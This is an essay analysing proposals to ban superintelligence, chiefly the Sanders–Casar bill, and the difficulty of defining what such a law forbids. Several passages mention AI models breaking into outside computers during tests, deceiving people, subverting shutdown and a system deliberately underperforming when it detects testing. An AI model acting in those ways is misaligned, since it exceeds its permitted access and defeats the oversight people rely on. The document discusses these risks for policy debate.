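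A supporter of a ban could reply that a ban is easier to undo than extinction. That justifies a lower standard of proof for a ban that has an end date or that a legislature can easily repeal. The supporter still bears some burden of proof, because Ball's worst fear is a small group that controls the technology and can't be voted out.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that being 60 or 70% confident in a picture of the future is not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. He argued that a law may lock in a mistake. He makes an exception for dangers that people understand well, such as the ability of a future quantum computer to break present encryption. Governments have already adopted new standards to address that danger. Ball opposed SB 1047, but he supported a milder California bill after OpenAI's first reasoning model convinced him that AI would soon improve quickly.

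But letting companies build superintelligence is also a policy that affects everybody, and Ball does not require 70% confidence in a good outcome before they start. His best-known estimate of the risk, 0.01%, would not meet his own standard either. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the whole concept unserious. Tegmark would reject a developer's application that relied on a number produced this way, and it is hard to see why Ball should accept it.

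## Writing a definition that a law can use

A statute that bans superintelligence has to define it. Ball's main objection in the debate that Shapira hosted in November 2025 was that legislators would struggle to agree on a definition, and that any definition they agreed on would also cover many systems that people want.

### Ball's mathematics example

Ball asked listeners to imagine an AI system that had solved every outstanding problem in mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in a decade or less. It would reason about the law and write code better than anybody. It would also speed up AI research, because it could run experiments in computer science. He guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He feared that, with GPT-5 on the market, a ban would become a rule about model numbers, and the government would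 allow GPT-6 but forbid GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

The mathematical part of Ball's forecast is coming true early, though many problems remain open after the AI proofs of 2026 and nobody has built quite the system he described. If Congress had defined superintelligence in 2025 as AI that outdoes the best living mathematicians, the law could have banned the systems behind these proofs, even though the proofs have endangered nobody. Here the evidence favors Ball. A definition based on one kind of hard thinking is a bad one, because a system can be far better than people at that kind without being a threat.

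The rest of Ball's example is less well supported. He described a system that is superhuman at many things at once and still safe, and the proofs are evidence about only one of those things. OpenAI and Anthropic, which released some of these proofs, also had models break into outside computers during tests in the same year. The timing also weakens Ball's case for waiting, because if abilities he expected around 2030 are arriving in 2026, legislators have less time to learn from experience than he supposed.

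Tegmark answered that his approval rule needs no definition of superintelligence. But someone still has to decide which systems need approval, or even spam filters would need it. Tegmark suggested requiring it for any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which is itself a loose definition.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main provisions:

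- Nobody may ever build or deploy artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- Nobody may build a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people.
- Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, stops at once. It can resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and clear rules.
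- After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI needs a charter from the department. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. In a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar compared this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and proposed a "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

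A few people inside the industry support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Some people who share the sponsors' fears do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two lawmakers but asked for "a more measured approach". If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

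The bill combines four ways of identifying dangerous AI: overall ability, a forbidden outcome, a list of warning traits and the amount of computing used in training. Legislators could also use scores on a set of tests. Each of these five methods fails in different cases.

### Overall ability

The bill's wording is weaker than that of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence in three ways. It requires superiority in most domains rather than essentially all, omits the word "significantly", and does not specify which humans the system must outperform.

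The meaning of "human" matters most. If it means an average adult, a present chatbot may already qualify as superintelligent, because few people can translate Korean, explain a tax rule and write a working program. If it means the best person in each field, no present model comes close to beating that person in most fields. Unless the law specifies which, a prosecutor would argue for the average adult, a company would argue for the best expert, and the court would have little basis for choosing between them.

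Someone also has to decide what counts as a domain. Suppose the law forbids a system because it beats people at 60 of the 80 tasks on an official list, or 75%. If the company persuades the regulator to add 50 tasks that depend on long personal acquaintance or practical experience, and people do better at all of them, the same system wins at only 60 of 130, or 46%, and becomes legal. A company could also avoid the ban by splitting one system into a dozen specialists, each better than people in only a few fields, and using software to route work between them.

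A test of overall ability would miss a narrow system extremely good at breaking into computers or designing pathogens but poor at everything else. Supporters of a ban might accept that gap, because other laws could cover such a system. The risk that the definition covers too much is harder to accept when the penalty is prison.

The sponsors' first definition would have covered far more. Their early September summary applied to systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI. According to BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill on military AI defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Axios noted that the sponsors announced their plan on the day OpenAI released Astra. If Astra qualifies as AGI, the first version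 might have outlawed it. The version they introduced is a real improvement because it requires a system to do better than people, not just match them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence differently in their 2025 bill on mandatory testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a system qualifies only if it can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and has the potential to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. A program that only proves theorems would therefore not be covered, however good it became. A mistake in this definition would do less damage than one in a criminal ban, because the bill only directs the government to test for superintelligence.

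### Scores on a set of tests

A numerical score might make a definition less vague. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Tegmark and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and tries to measure it with a score out of 100%. The score covers ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability contributes up to 10%. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

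These totals are out of date, but the uneven scores behind them still matter to anyone drafting a law. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a gap that an average hides. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no lasting memory would reach 90%, and so would one that scored nine out of ten in everything. The two might pose very different dangers, but a law with a 90% threshold would treat them alike.

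Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a legal ceiling would reward them for doing badly. The paper warns that developers can work around a missing ability, for example by giving a model that has no memory a huge amount of text to read each time. A company that wanted a low score could submit a version without memory for the official test, then add memory afterward with separate software.

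A full score also means only that the system performs like a well-educated adult, so the scale stops before superintelligence begins. Extending it would require tests that no person can pass and a reliable way to mark them. Mathematics has a reliable way, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody has an equivalent for political judgment or persuasion, where an examiner may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a manipulative one. Test scores are useful for tracking progress toward human-level AI, but a law cannot use them to define the superintelligence it bans.

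### Warning traits

A law that forbids only finished superintelligence might come into play too late, since its supporters believe that people could not undo a loss of control. The six precursor characteristics are meant to stop development earlier. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call between them describe five:

- automating AI research and development or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
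- helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- changing its own functions

The sponsors' early September summary also names subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability that the department should see removed.

Reason's Del Schlangen argued in November 2026 that this list would outlaw AI systems already in use. The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one, including inside a company. Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they complained that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,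 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. He concedes that people can argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that simply automate it.

The criticism is sound, and one could extend it. Pluribus, a 2019 poker program, beat professional players partly by bluffing, which is a form of deception. A fraud detector that retrains itself each night might count as changing its own functions, depending on the exact wording. Neither program could plausibly lead to superintelligence, so a court might exempt them, but their owners would have to rely on the court's judgment.

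Casar said at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. This reassures people who make small or specialized systems but doesn't answer the complaint about the leading models. The sponsors' summary offers a better answer, that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed those capabilities. That might work for weapons design, where a developer can leave certain material out of the training data. It would hardly work for AI research, because a model can do that if it writes good code, plans experiments and reads results, and customers pay for all three skills.

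The sponsors may want to stop today's leading models. Sanders compared AI development to racing toward a cliff, when a driver should "hit the brakes". That position is coherent, but a temporary pause would be enough to stop those models, and a permanent criminal ban on the traits goes further. If the sponsors want the broader ban, they should defend it as a ban on much of present AI.

The list would also miss any dangerous trait that nobody thought to include. Drug laws have had a similar problem, because chemists kept altering banned molecules slightly to make new drugs that were still legal. In 1986 Congress responded with a law against substances "substantially similar" to banned ones. The phrase "could lead to" might similarly cover traits missing from the list, but, like the 1986 law, it would make it less clear what is banned.

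### Reckless and intentional violations

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as to those who meant to break it. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. An engineer could therefore commit a crime by training a model that she knew might have a forbidden trait, even if she hoped it would not.

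Recklessness is the right standard for a ban on superintelligence. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. If prosecutors had to prove intent, a company could say it had only meant to build a better chatbot. A company that avoided testing for dangerous abilities would be even harder to prosecute, because it could say it never knew about them.

The standard becomes unfair when nobody can tell what the law forbids. The US Constitution doesn't allow criminal laws so vague that ordinary people must guess at their meaning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury". A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would invite the same challenge. Congress could reduce that risk by making the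 six traits a complete list, with a published test for each, so that an engineer could check beforehand whether her model was legal.

### A "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Reason reports that he then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

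The idea has some unexpected support. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). He could still favor a constrained form. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, and proposes a committee drawn from both houses to prepare the response.

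A narrower ban has a clear advantage because it forbids something a company does, and courts are more used to judging conduct than intelligence. A system that solved mathematics would stay legal as long as nobody used it to build its successor. But Ball's example included a system that speeds up AI research, and he considered it safe. He and Casar would therefore disagree about it, but they would be arguing about the activity that supporters of a ban fear most.

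The ban could have at least three meanings, with very different results. One would forbid any use of AI to build better AI. Under that meaning, every leading company would already be breaking the law, and so would a student who asked a chatbot to correct the code for a small language model.

A law could instead forbid a company from letting AI do more than a certain share of its research. Somebody would then have to measure that share. Anthropic's estimate of its own share relied on ratings by its models, and a company facing a legal limit would have an incentive to choose a method that produced a low estimate.

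The ban could instead apply only when AI systems design and build their successors with no people involved. *A Definition of AGI* uses a similar test for "Recursive AI", which can carry out the whole process of AI research without human input. No company is known to have reached that point, so this ban would stop little useful work today. But it would be easy to evade, because a company could pay one engineer to approve each step. If the AI proposed 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day, she would have about 29 seconds to review each one, and the company could truthfully say that a person had authorized them all.

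A workable law would probably have to specify the decisions that people must make, such as whether to start a large training run or give a new model access to the company's computers, and require that they have enough time and information to refuse. The present bill forbids the *capacity* to automate AI research, so it covers models that lawyers and accountants use for other work. The law could instead forbid only the use of models to automate AI research, which would remove most of Reason's objection to this trait. Inspectors would then need to watch what companies do inside their own buildings, since testing the model would not reveal a violation.

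### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure. For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) the developer trains the model on. The developer can therefore calculate before training whether the model will exceed the threshold.

The result is only loosely related to danger. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the bill's threshold for advanced AI. Anyone can download the model, and hardly anyone now thinks it is close to superintelligence. Later that year the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.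 The bill would have paused Llama 3.1 and permitted V3, even though V3 did better on most tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

The mismatch between compute and capability grows with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would therefore permit more capable models each year, and a threshold that falls to compensate would eventually cover ordinary research.

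A company could stay below the limit by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The formula counts only the computing power used in training, so the company could also use more when people run the model, letting it work longer on each problem. Regulators can write rules against some of this, but they would have to keep up with methods that change every year.

Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which developers to monitor. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure of 10²⁵ operations to do this. A model above that threshold counts as a possible systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, and the developer has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. If the threshold is too low, a company does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders and Casar bill would stop the company's work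 until a new government department was ready.

### Forbidden outcomes

The other half of the bill's definition, a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, is closest to what supporters of a ban fear. It also answers Ball's example well, because it would not cover his mathematical system if that system really is harmless. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the whole bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, but those benefits do not require a system that can overthrow humanity. At most, one could argue that the same general abilities might produce both.

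The earlier version in the September summary was less careful. It included systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining the U.S. government", which a prosecutor might stretch to cover a program that writes political propaganda. Accounts of the bill as introduced don't mention this clause.

It is hard to prove that a system could take over the world. Tegmark and Ball could examine the same system and disagree about whether it had this ability, as they disagree about superintelligence in general. No laboratory can safely let a system try, so regulators would have to infer the ability from simpler tests, such as whether the system can copy itself to another computer or persuade a stranger to send money. A system might also detect signs that it was being tested and deliberately do badly.

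The wording would also miss dangers that build up slowly or involve several systems. People could come to depend on a model as heavily as they do on Ball's imagined Claude 10, and so lose much of their power without any system planning it. Ten systems from different companies might together do what none could do alone, and each company could then show that its own product was legal.

A good statute would use these methods for different purposes. A compute threshold is easy to check but often inaccurate, so it should determine only who reports to the government. The law could use warning traits to decide which systems need closer examination or a safeguard. The criminal ban could depend on the outcome people want to prevent, with published tests for the abilities that would lead to it. Such a law would still misclassify some systems near the boundary, but Ball's objection is weaker against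 a law that starts with reporting requirements than against one that uses a single definition to send people to prison.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom has the same drafting problem and less chance of becoming law. The government opposes it, and the 70 or so members of the Commons and Lords who backed it in ControlAI's letter are roughly 5% of Parliament. Because Sobel is not a minister, it is a private member's bill. The government controls most of the Commons' debating time, and such bills rarely pass without its help.

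ControlAI's own proposals depend partly on warning traits. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti and colleagues proposed forbidding AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the second rule would ban some present models, so British legislators who adopted that approach would soon face the objection that Reason makes to the American bill. The letter is a useful measure of political support for the aim of a ban, but the 70 members who signed it may not agree on a definition.

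### When the government calls all AI "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). It is unclear whether the adviser met the November 28 deadline. Giella reported on December 6 that the term's meaning was still causing confusion and that some agencies still used "AI".

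Trump's remarks show the confusion. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. In his sense of the word, he was talking about ordinary competition with China over AI, but someone who uses the Statement's definition would think he was urging the country into the race that Tegmark calls suicidal.

The order can't change the meaning of an act of Congress, so it wouldn't affect a ban with its own definition. But American statutes often borrow definitions from elsewhere in federal law, and a ban that borrowed one based on the new federal usage might cover every AI system in the country. The new usage could distort opinion polls sooner. A person who hears "Should Congress ban superintelligence?" may now think the question is about ChatGPT, so pollsters will have to describe the system instead of relying on the name.

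### One model under nine definitions

OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, would be legal under some of these definitions and illegal under others. The answers below are judgments based on public evidence, and OpenAI's lawyers would dispute several.

| Definition | Does it cover Astra? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Statement: far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | In October OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours |
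| The sponsors' early September summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Probably | OpenAI's president said it could qualify as AGI |
| The bill as introduced: beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Unclear | Plausibly yes against an average adult, and no against the best person in each field |
| Score across ten abilities | Can't settle it | Even full marks would show only the level of a well-educated adult |
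| Warning trait: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research |
| Recursive self-improvement with no people involved | No | Researchers still choose the tasks and hand them to the agents |
| Training compute of at least 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly | Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 passed this level in 2023 |
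| Able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | No sign of it | Nobody has a safe way to test for it directly |
| Federal usage since September 2026 | Yes | The term now applies to all AI |

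## The objection that a ban needs a worked-out plan first

A criminal law has to be precise about what it forbids, but the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence long and leaves the details to others. Ball thought this was a good reason to oppose the statement. Within days of its launch, he was arguing online with several of its defenders about whether people may call for a ban before anyone has worked out how it would operate.

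### The exchange of October 2025

Mowshowitz recorded much of the argument on his blog, thezvi. Ball began by calling the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he reasoned that nobody can show superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban that lasts until somebody shows this needs an approved place to build it. Ball expected governments to run that place and called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

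Alexander answered that people can declare what they value before they write the plans, as opponents of slavery did. He also disputed Ball's guess about the form a ban would take, and asked why even the ban Ball predicted would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted that the comparison with slavery made some sense. If the Statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, he wrote, he "would have remained silent". The "until proven safe" condition troubled him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, who had assumed the drafters added the condition to please people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was mistaken and would have objected to a permanent ban too.

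Ball's position is more reasonable than it looks. Under a permanent ban, nobody has to decide who may build superintelligence, but a conditional ban leaves open who does the dangerous research needed to meet its condition. This is a real gap in the Statement, though another sentence about which research stays legal could have narrowed it without a complete plan.

Tegmark then argued that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before they had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that a child-labor law is far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Ball preferred practical work that gradually improves the outlook.

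In the debate that Shapira hosted the next month, Tegmark used the example of child pornography instead. He said people first broadly agreed that the law should forbid it, which gave experts a reason to settle the age limit and other details. He therefore considered the Statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". Ball said he would have been open to a different statement, such as one that said "We need to investigate". But that sentence contains even less of a plan than a call for a ban does. Ball objected at least partly to the Statement's aim, so a more detailed version might not have persuaded him.

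### How a vague statement can lead to a detailed law

Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both defended the Statement as common sense that people needed to say in public. Its purpose, according to the preamble, is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

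Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately want a ban, but each will speak up only if she expects at least 40 others to join her. If each of them thinks she has ten allies, all 60 stay silent. Now suppose every senator receives a sealed letter with the true number. Each of the 60 then knows she has 59 allies, but she doesn't know whether they received the letter too, so she may still expect them to keep quiet. If the clerk instead reads the number aloud in the chamber, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. All 60 can then speak up, even though nobody has changed her mind about the ban.

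A public list of signatures works like the announcement in the chamber. It can also help get the missing plan written. A serious bill takes lawyers, engineers and months of staff time, and few politicians will commit those to a cause they expect to lose. When Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have signed the same sentence, a politician can guess that there are votes in both parties. People in the industry have also thought that public opposition could stop them. Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it go ahead.

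But it is unclear which shared view this list makes common knowledge. The preamble opposes a rush, whereas the sentence people signed calls for a prohibition. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, says he signed because he opposes a rush, especially one that relies on recursive self-improvement. Russell did not consider the Statement a ban in the usual sense. A reader of the list can safely conclude that the signers don't want anyone to build superintelligence soon under present conditions, but not that they all support 20-year prison sentences.

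Bills followed in the United States and Britain within a year. The Statement may have helped, but the break-ins of summer 2026 and a series of startling AI results came in between, so nobody can say how much.

### How earlier bans began

The British campaign against the slave trade had more of a plan than Alexander's comparison suggests. The campaigners who founded a society in London in 1787 asked Parliament to end only the trade, not slavery itself, partly because Parliament could control British ships more easily than property in the colonies. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but did not vote to free the enslaved people in most of the empire until 1833. The details of the later act mattered a great deal. It paid the owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

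American abolition fits Alexander's account better. William Lloyd Garrison began demanding immediate emancipation in 1831 without a plan for achieving it. The Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in 1865 after a civil war, is only two sentences long and leaves enforcement to later acts of Congress. It also makes an exception for the punishment of crime, which Southern states used to arrest freed people on petty charges and hire them out as forced labor. Better drafting would have spared many people this treatment, but it would have been absurd to oppose the amendment until somebody had a full plan.

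The history of child labor law partly supports both Tegmark and Ball. American reformers founded a national committee in 1904, and Congress passed its first law in 1916. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1918 and a second one in 1922, and Congress didn't pass a lasting one until 1938. Public support outlived two failed plans, as Tegmark would expect. But the process took 34 years, and people who think superintelligence could arrive within a few years don't have that long, so they have to draft a ban while they campaign for it.

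The history of child pornography law roughly matches Tegmark's description. Congress set the age limit at 16 in 1977 and raised it to 18 in 1984. But Ball's reply still applies. Lawmakers could correct the age limit later because the first law already protected most children. If a definition of superintelligence misses the one system that matters, lawmakers may have no chance to correct it.

An arms control treaty with a clear goal can still fail if it has no means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge biological weapons program. The campaign against landmines, by contrast, started in 1992 with a demand for a total ban and had a treaty by 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

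Alcohol prohibition may be the best precedent for Ball's objection. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress then set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol, which outlawed the beer and light wine that some of the amendment's supporters had expected to keep. The country repealed the amendment in 1933.

These cases show that people can start a movement without a plan, but not that the movement will do good. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point about demands that once seemed too radical to discuss, noting that some ended slavery and others brought in communism and fascism.

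### What the objection gets right

Prohibition is an example of how support for a slogan can be used to pass a law that some supporters did not want. The economics blogger Noah Smith had the same worry in 2026, when a friend asked him to sign "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists that called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI but named no policy. Smith refused. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, published on Noahpinion, he explained that the organizers might publish specific policies later, and few people would remember who had signed only the vague version. He also suspected that those policies would reflect the views of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had helped revise the text. Its last line matched Acemoglu's long-standing proposal to steer AI toward helping workers, which Smith considers unworkable.

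Experience with the 2023 pause letter supports Smith. Mowshowitz declined to sign it and complains that for years people have used it to mock anyone who worries about AI, including those who never wanted a pause. This also suggests that refusing to sign protects people less than Smith hoped.

A goal can be popular because nobody has said what achieving it would require. Independent Institute's *President Biden's Climate Pledge* makes this criticism of promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which most people like better than the specific policies that would cut them. One reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, compared the superintelligence ban to "defund the police" and "build the wall". The institute's poll has the same weakness, because its question about superhuman AI did not mention prison terms or the cost of enforcement.

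The details can also change someone's mind. On September 3, 2026, Sanders posted on X that the world needed an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Marcus wrote that he was "OK with the tweet", but the same day he opposed the proposal behind it because it included a permanent ban. This is what Ball would predict. But Marcus could change his mind because the sponsors had published their proposal before any vote, as legislatures normally do with bills. The risk Smith describes is greatest when a bill moves so fast that its early supporters have no time to object.

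Ball found a stronger example in the conduct of the Trump administration, which does not want to ban superintelligence. His *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that the June order on voluntary testing had turned into compulsory licensing. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. If he is right, officials had acted on a sense of danger without deciding what would count as safe, and companies could not know how to comply. A ban with equally unclear requirements would be worse, because breaking it could be a crime.

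### The builders' own lack of a plan

Mowshowitz answered Ball by writing out the alternative to a ban as a policy too. If nobody forbids superintelligence, companies will build it soon after they are able to, whether or not they can control it. That policy would not feel nice to sign either, and he thought Ball and Krishnan had offered no third option.

Some of the builders now say openly that they have no plan. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his post and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

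In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that he had not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody built it in 2027. He thought the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research by then was somewhat less than half. In his view, a plan is good only if it needs no more time than that and still works if superintelligence comes later. Supporters of a ban should check that their own proposals meet the second condition, because a law written in alarm about 2027 might still have to work in 2040.

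A letter from Bernie Sanders's Senate office quotes promises the companies once made to stop in some circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Sanders accused the companies of betraying these promises. Each promise was a conditional ban that a company imposed on itself, and each had the problem that Ball found in the Statement, since someone has to judge whether the condition applies, and here that would be the company itself.

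OpenAI has also dropped the demand for a finished plan when it suits the company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He did name the sort of law he wanted, mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits.

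The demand for a plan applies to both sides, and opponents' lack of a plan doesn't make a ban a good idea. Ball can also argue that gradual regulation is a plan, because institutions learn as they go. He told 80,000 Hours that he fears locking in a mistake. That fear is a reason to write an end date or a review into a ban. It is a weaker reason to let companies build superintelligence, because one that nobody can control would lock in a bad outcome far more firmly than a statute would.

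### How much detail each kind of document needs

Much of the October argument came from judging a letter as if it were a bill.

| Document | What it does | What it has to settle | What it can leave for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Makes the signers' wishes public | An aim that all the signers understand in the same way | Nearly everything else |
| Manifesto or policy paper | Argues that the aim is achievable | At least one method that could work | Exact thresholds and legal wording |
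| Bill | Gives officials power to stop and punish people | Definitions, penalties, the agency in charge and how the ban ends | Technical tests that need regular updating |
| Treaty | Binds governments that distrust one another | Inspections, and the response to cheating and to countries that stay out | How each country writes its own law |

By this standard the Statement is nearly detailed enough. Its weakness is the word "prohibition", which signers have taken to mean different things. Some of the ban's advocates also already had plans in October 2025. Eight months earlier, Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, had proposed a way to prevent the building of AGI, and he helps lead the institute that published the Statement. Miotti and colleagues had published a plan in 2024. The Statement endorses neither plan, probably because many signers would have refused to sign a particular one.

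A plan detailed enough to become law would need at least these parts:

1. A definition with published tests, so that a company can check whether a model is legal before training it.
2. A list of the research that stays legal, and a decision about who, if anyone, may do the rest.
3. A way to detect violations, including work that a company never releases.
4. Penalties, with a right of appeal to a court.
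5. Limits on the agency that enforces the ban.
6. A policy toward countries that refuse to join.
7. Rules for ending the ban, including who judges the scientific consensus and how the public gives its consent.
8. Money and computing power for safety research while the ban lasts.
9. Instructions for an emergency in which somebody builds a superintelligence anyway.

In October 2025, Ball asked for the decision about research. A ban without that decision would be unfair to scientists who want to obey the law, and might stop the work that could one day make the ban unnecessary.

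### Whether the bills and the draft treaty meet the demand

The Sanders and Casar bill covers several of these parts. It has penalties, an agency and a threshold for monitoring, and according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, it would direct the United States to seek international agreements. Its definition is the weakest part, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues. The ban is permanent, so the bill also has no rule for ending it. That avoids Ball's worry about the "until proven safe" clause, but it drops both conditions that the Statement's signers agreed to. Somebody who signed a conditional prohibition has not endorsed a permanent one, and Smith feared this kind of substitution.

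MIRI's draft treaty focuses on issues that a national bill handles badly, such as inspections and countries that don't join. Neither the treaty nor a national bill is a complete plan by itself.

Ball could fairly say that the details turned out as ugly as he predicted, since few people would gladly endorse a 20-year sentence. But the sponsors also improved the draft in public, as Alexander would have hoped, by narrowing their definition of superintelligence in the 20 days between announcing the bill and introducing it. Events in 2026 suggest that supporters of a ban owe the public a plan before a legislature votes, but that it is unreasonable to demand the plan before they can even call for a ban.

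### Ball's alternative, and how his view changed in 2026

Ball prefers small measures that lawmakers can adjust as they learn, such as disclosure rules, technical standards and outside audits. Illinois enacted one such measure in July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The audits start in January 2028, which would be too late if Mowshowitz's fears about 2027 come true.

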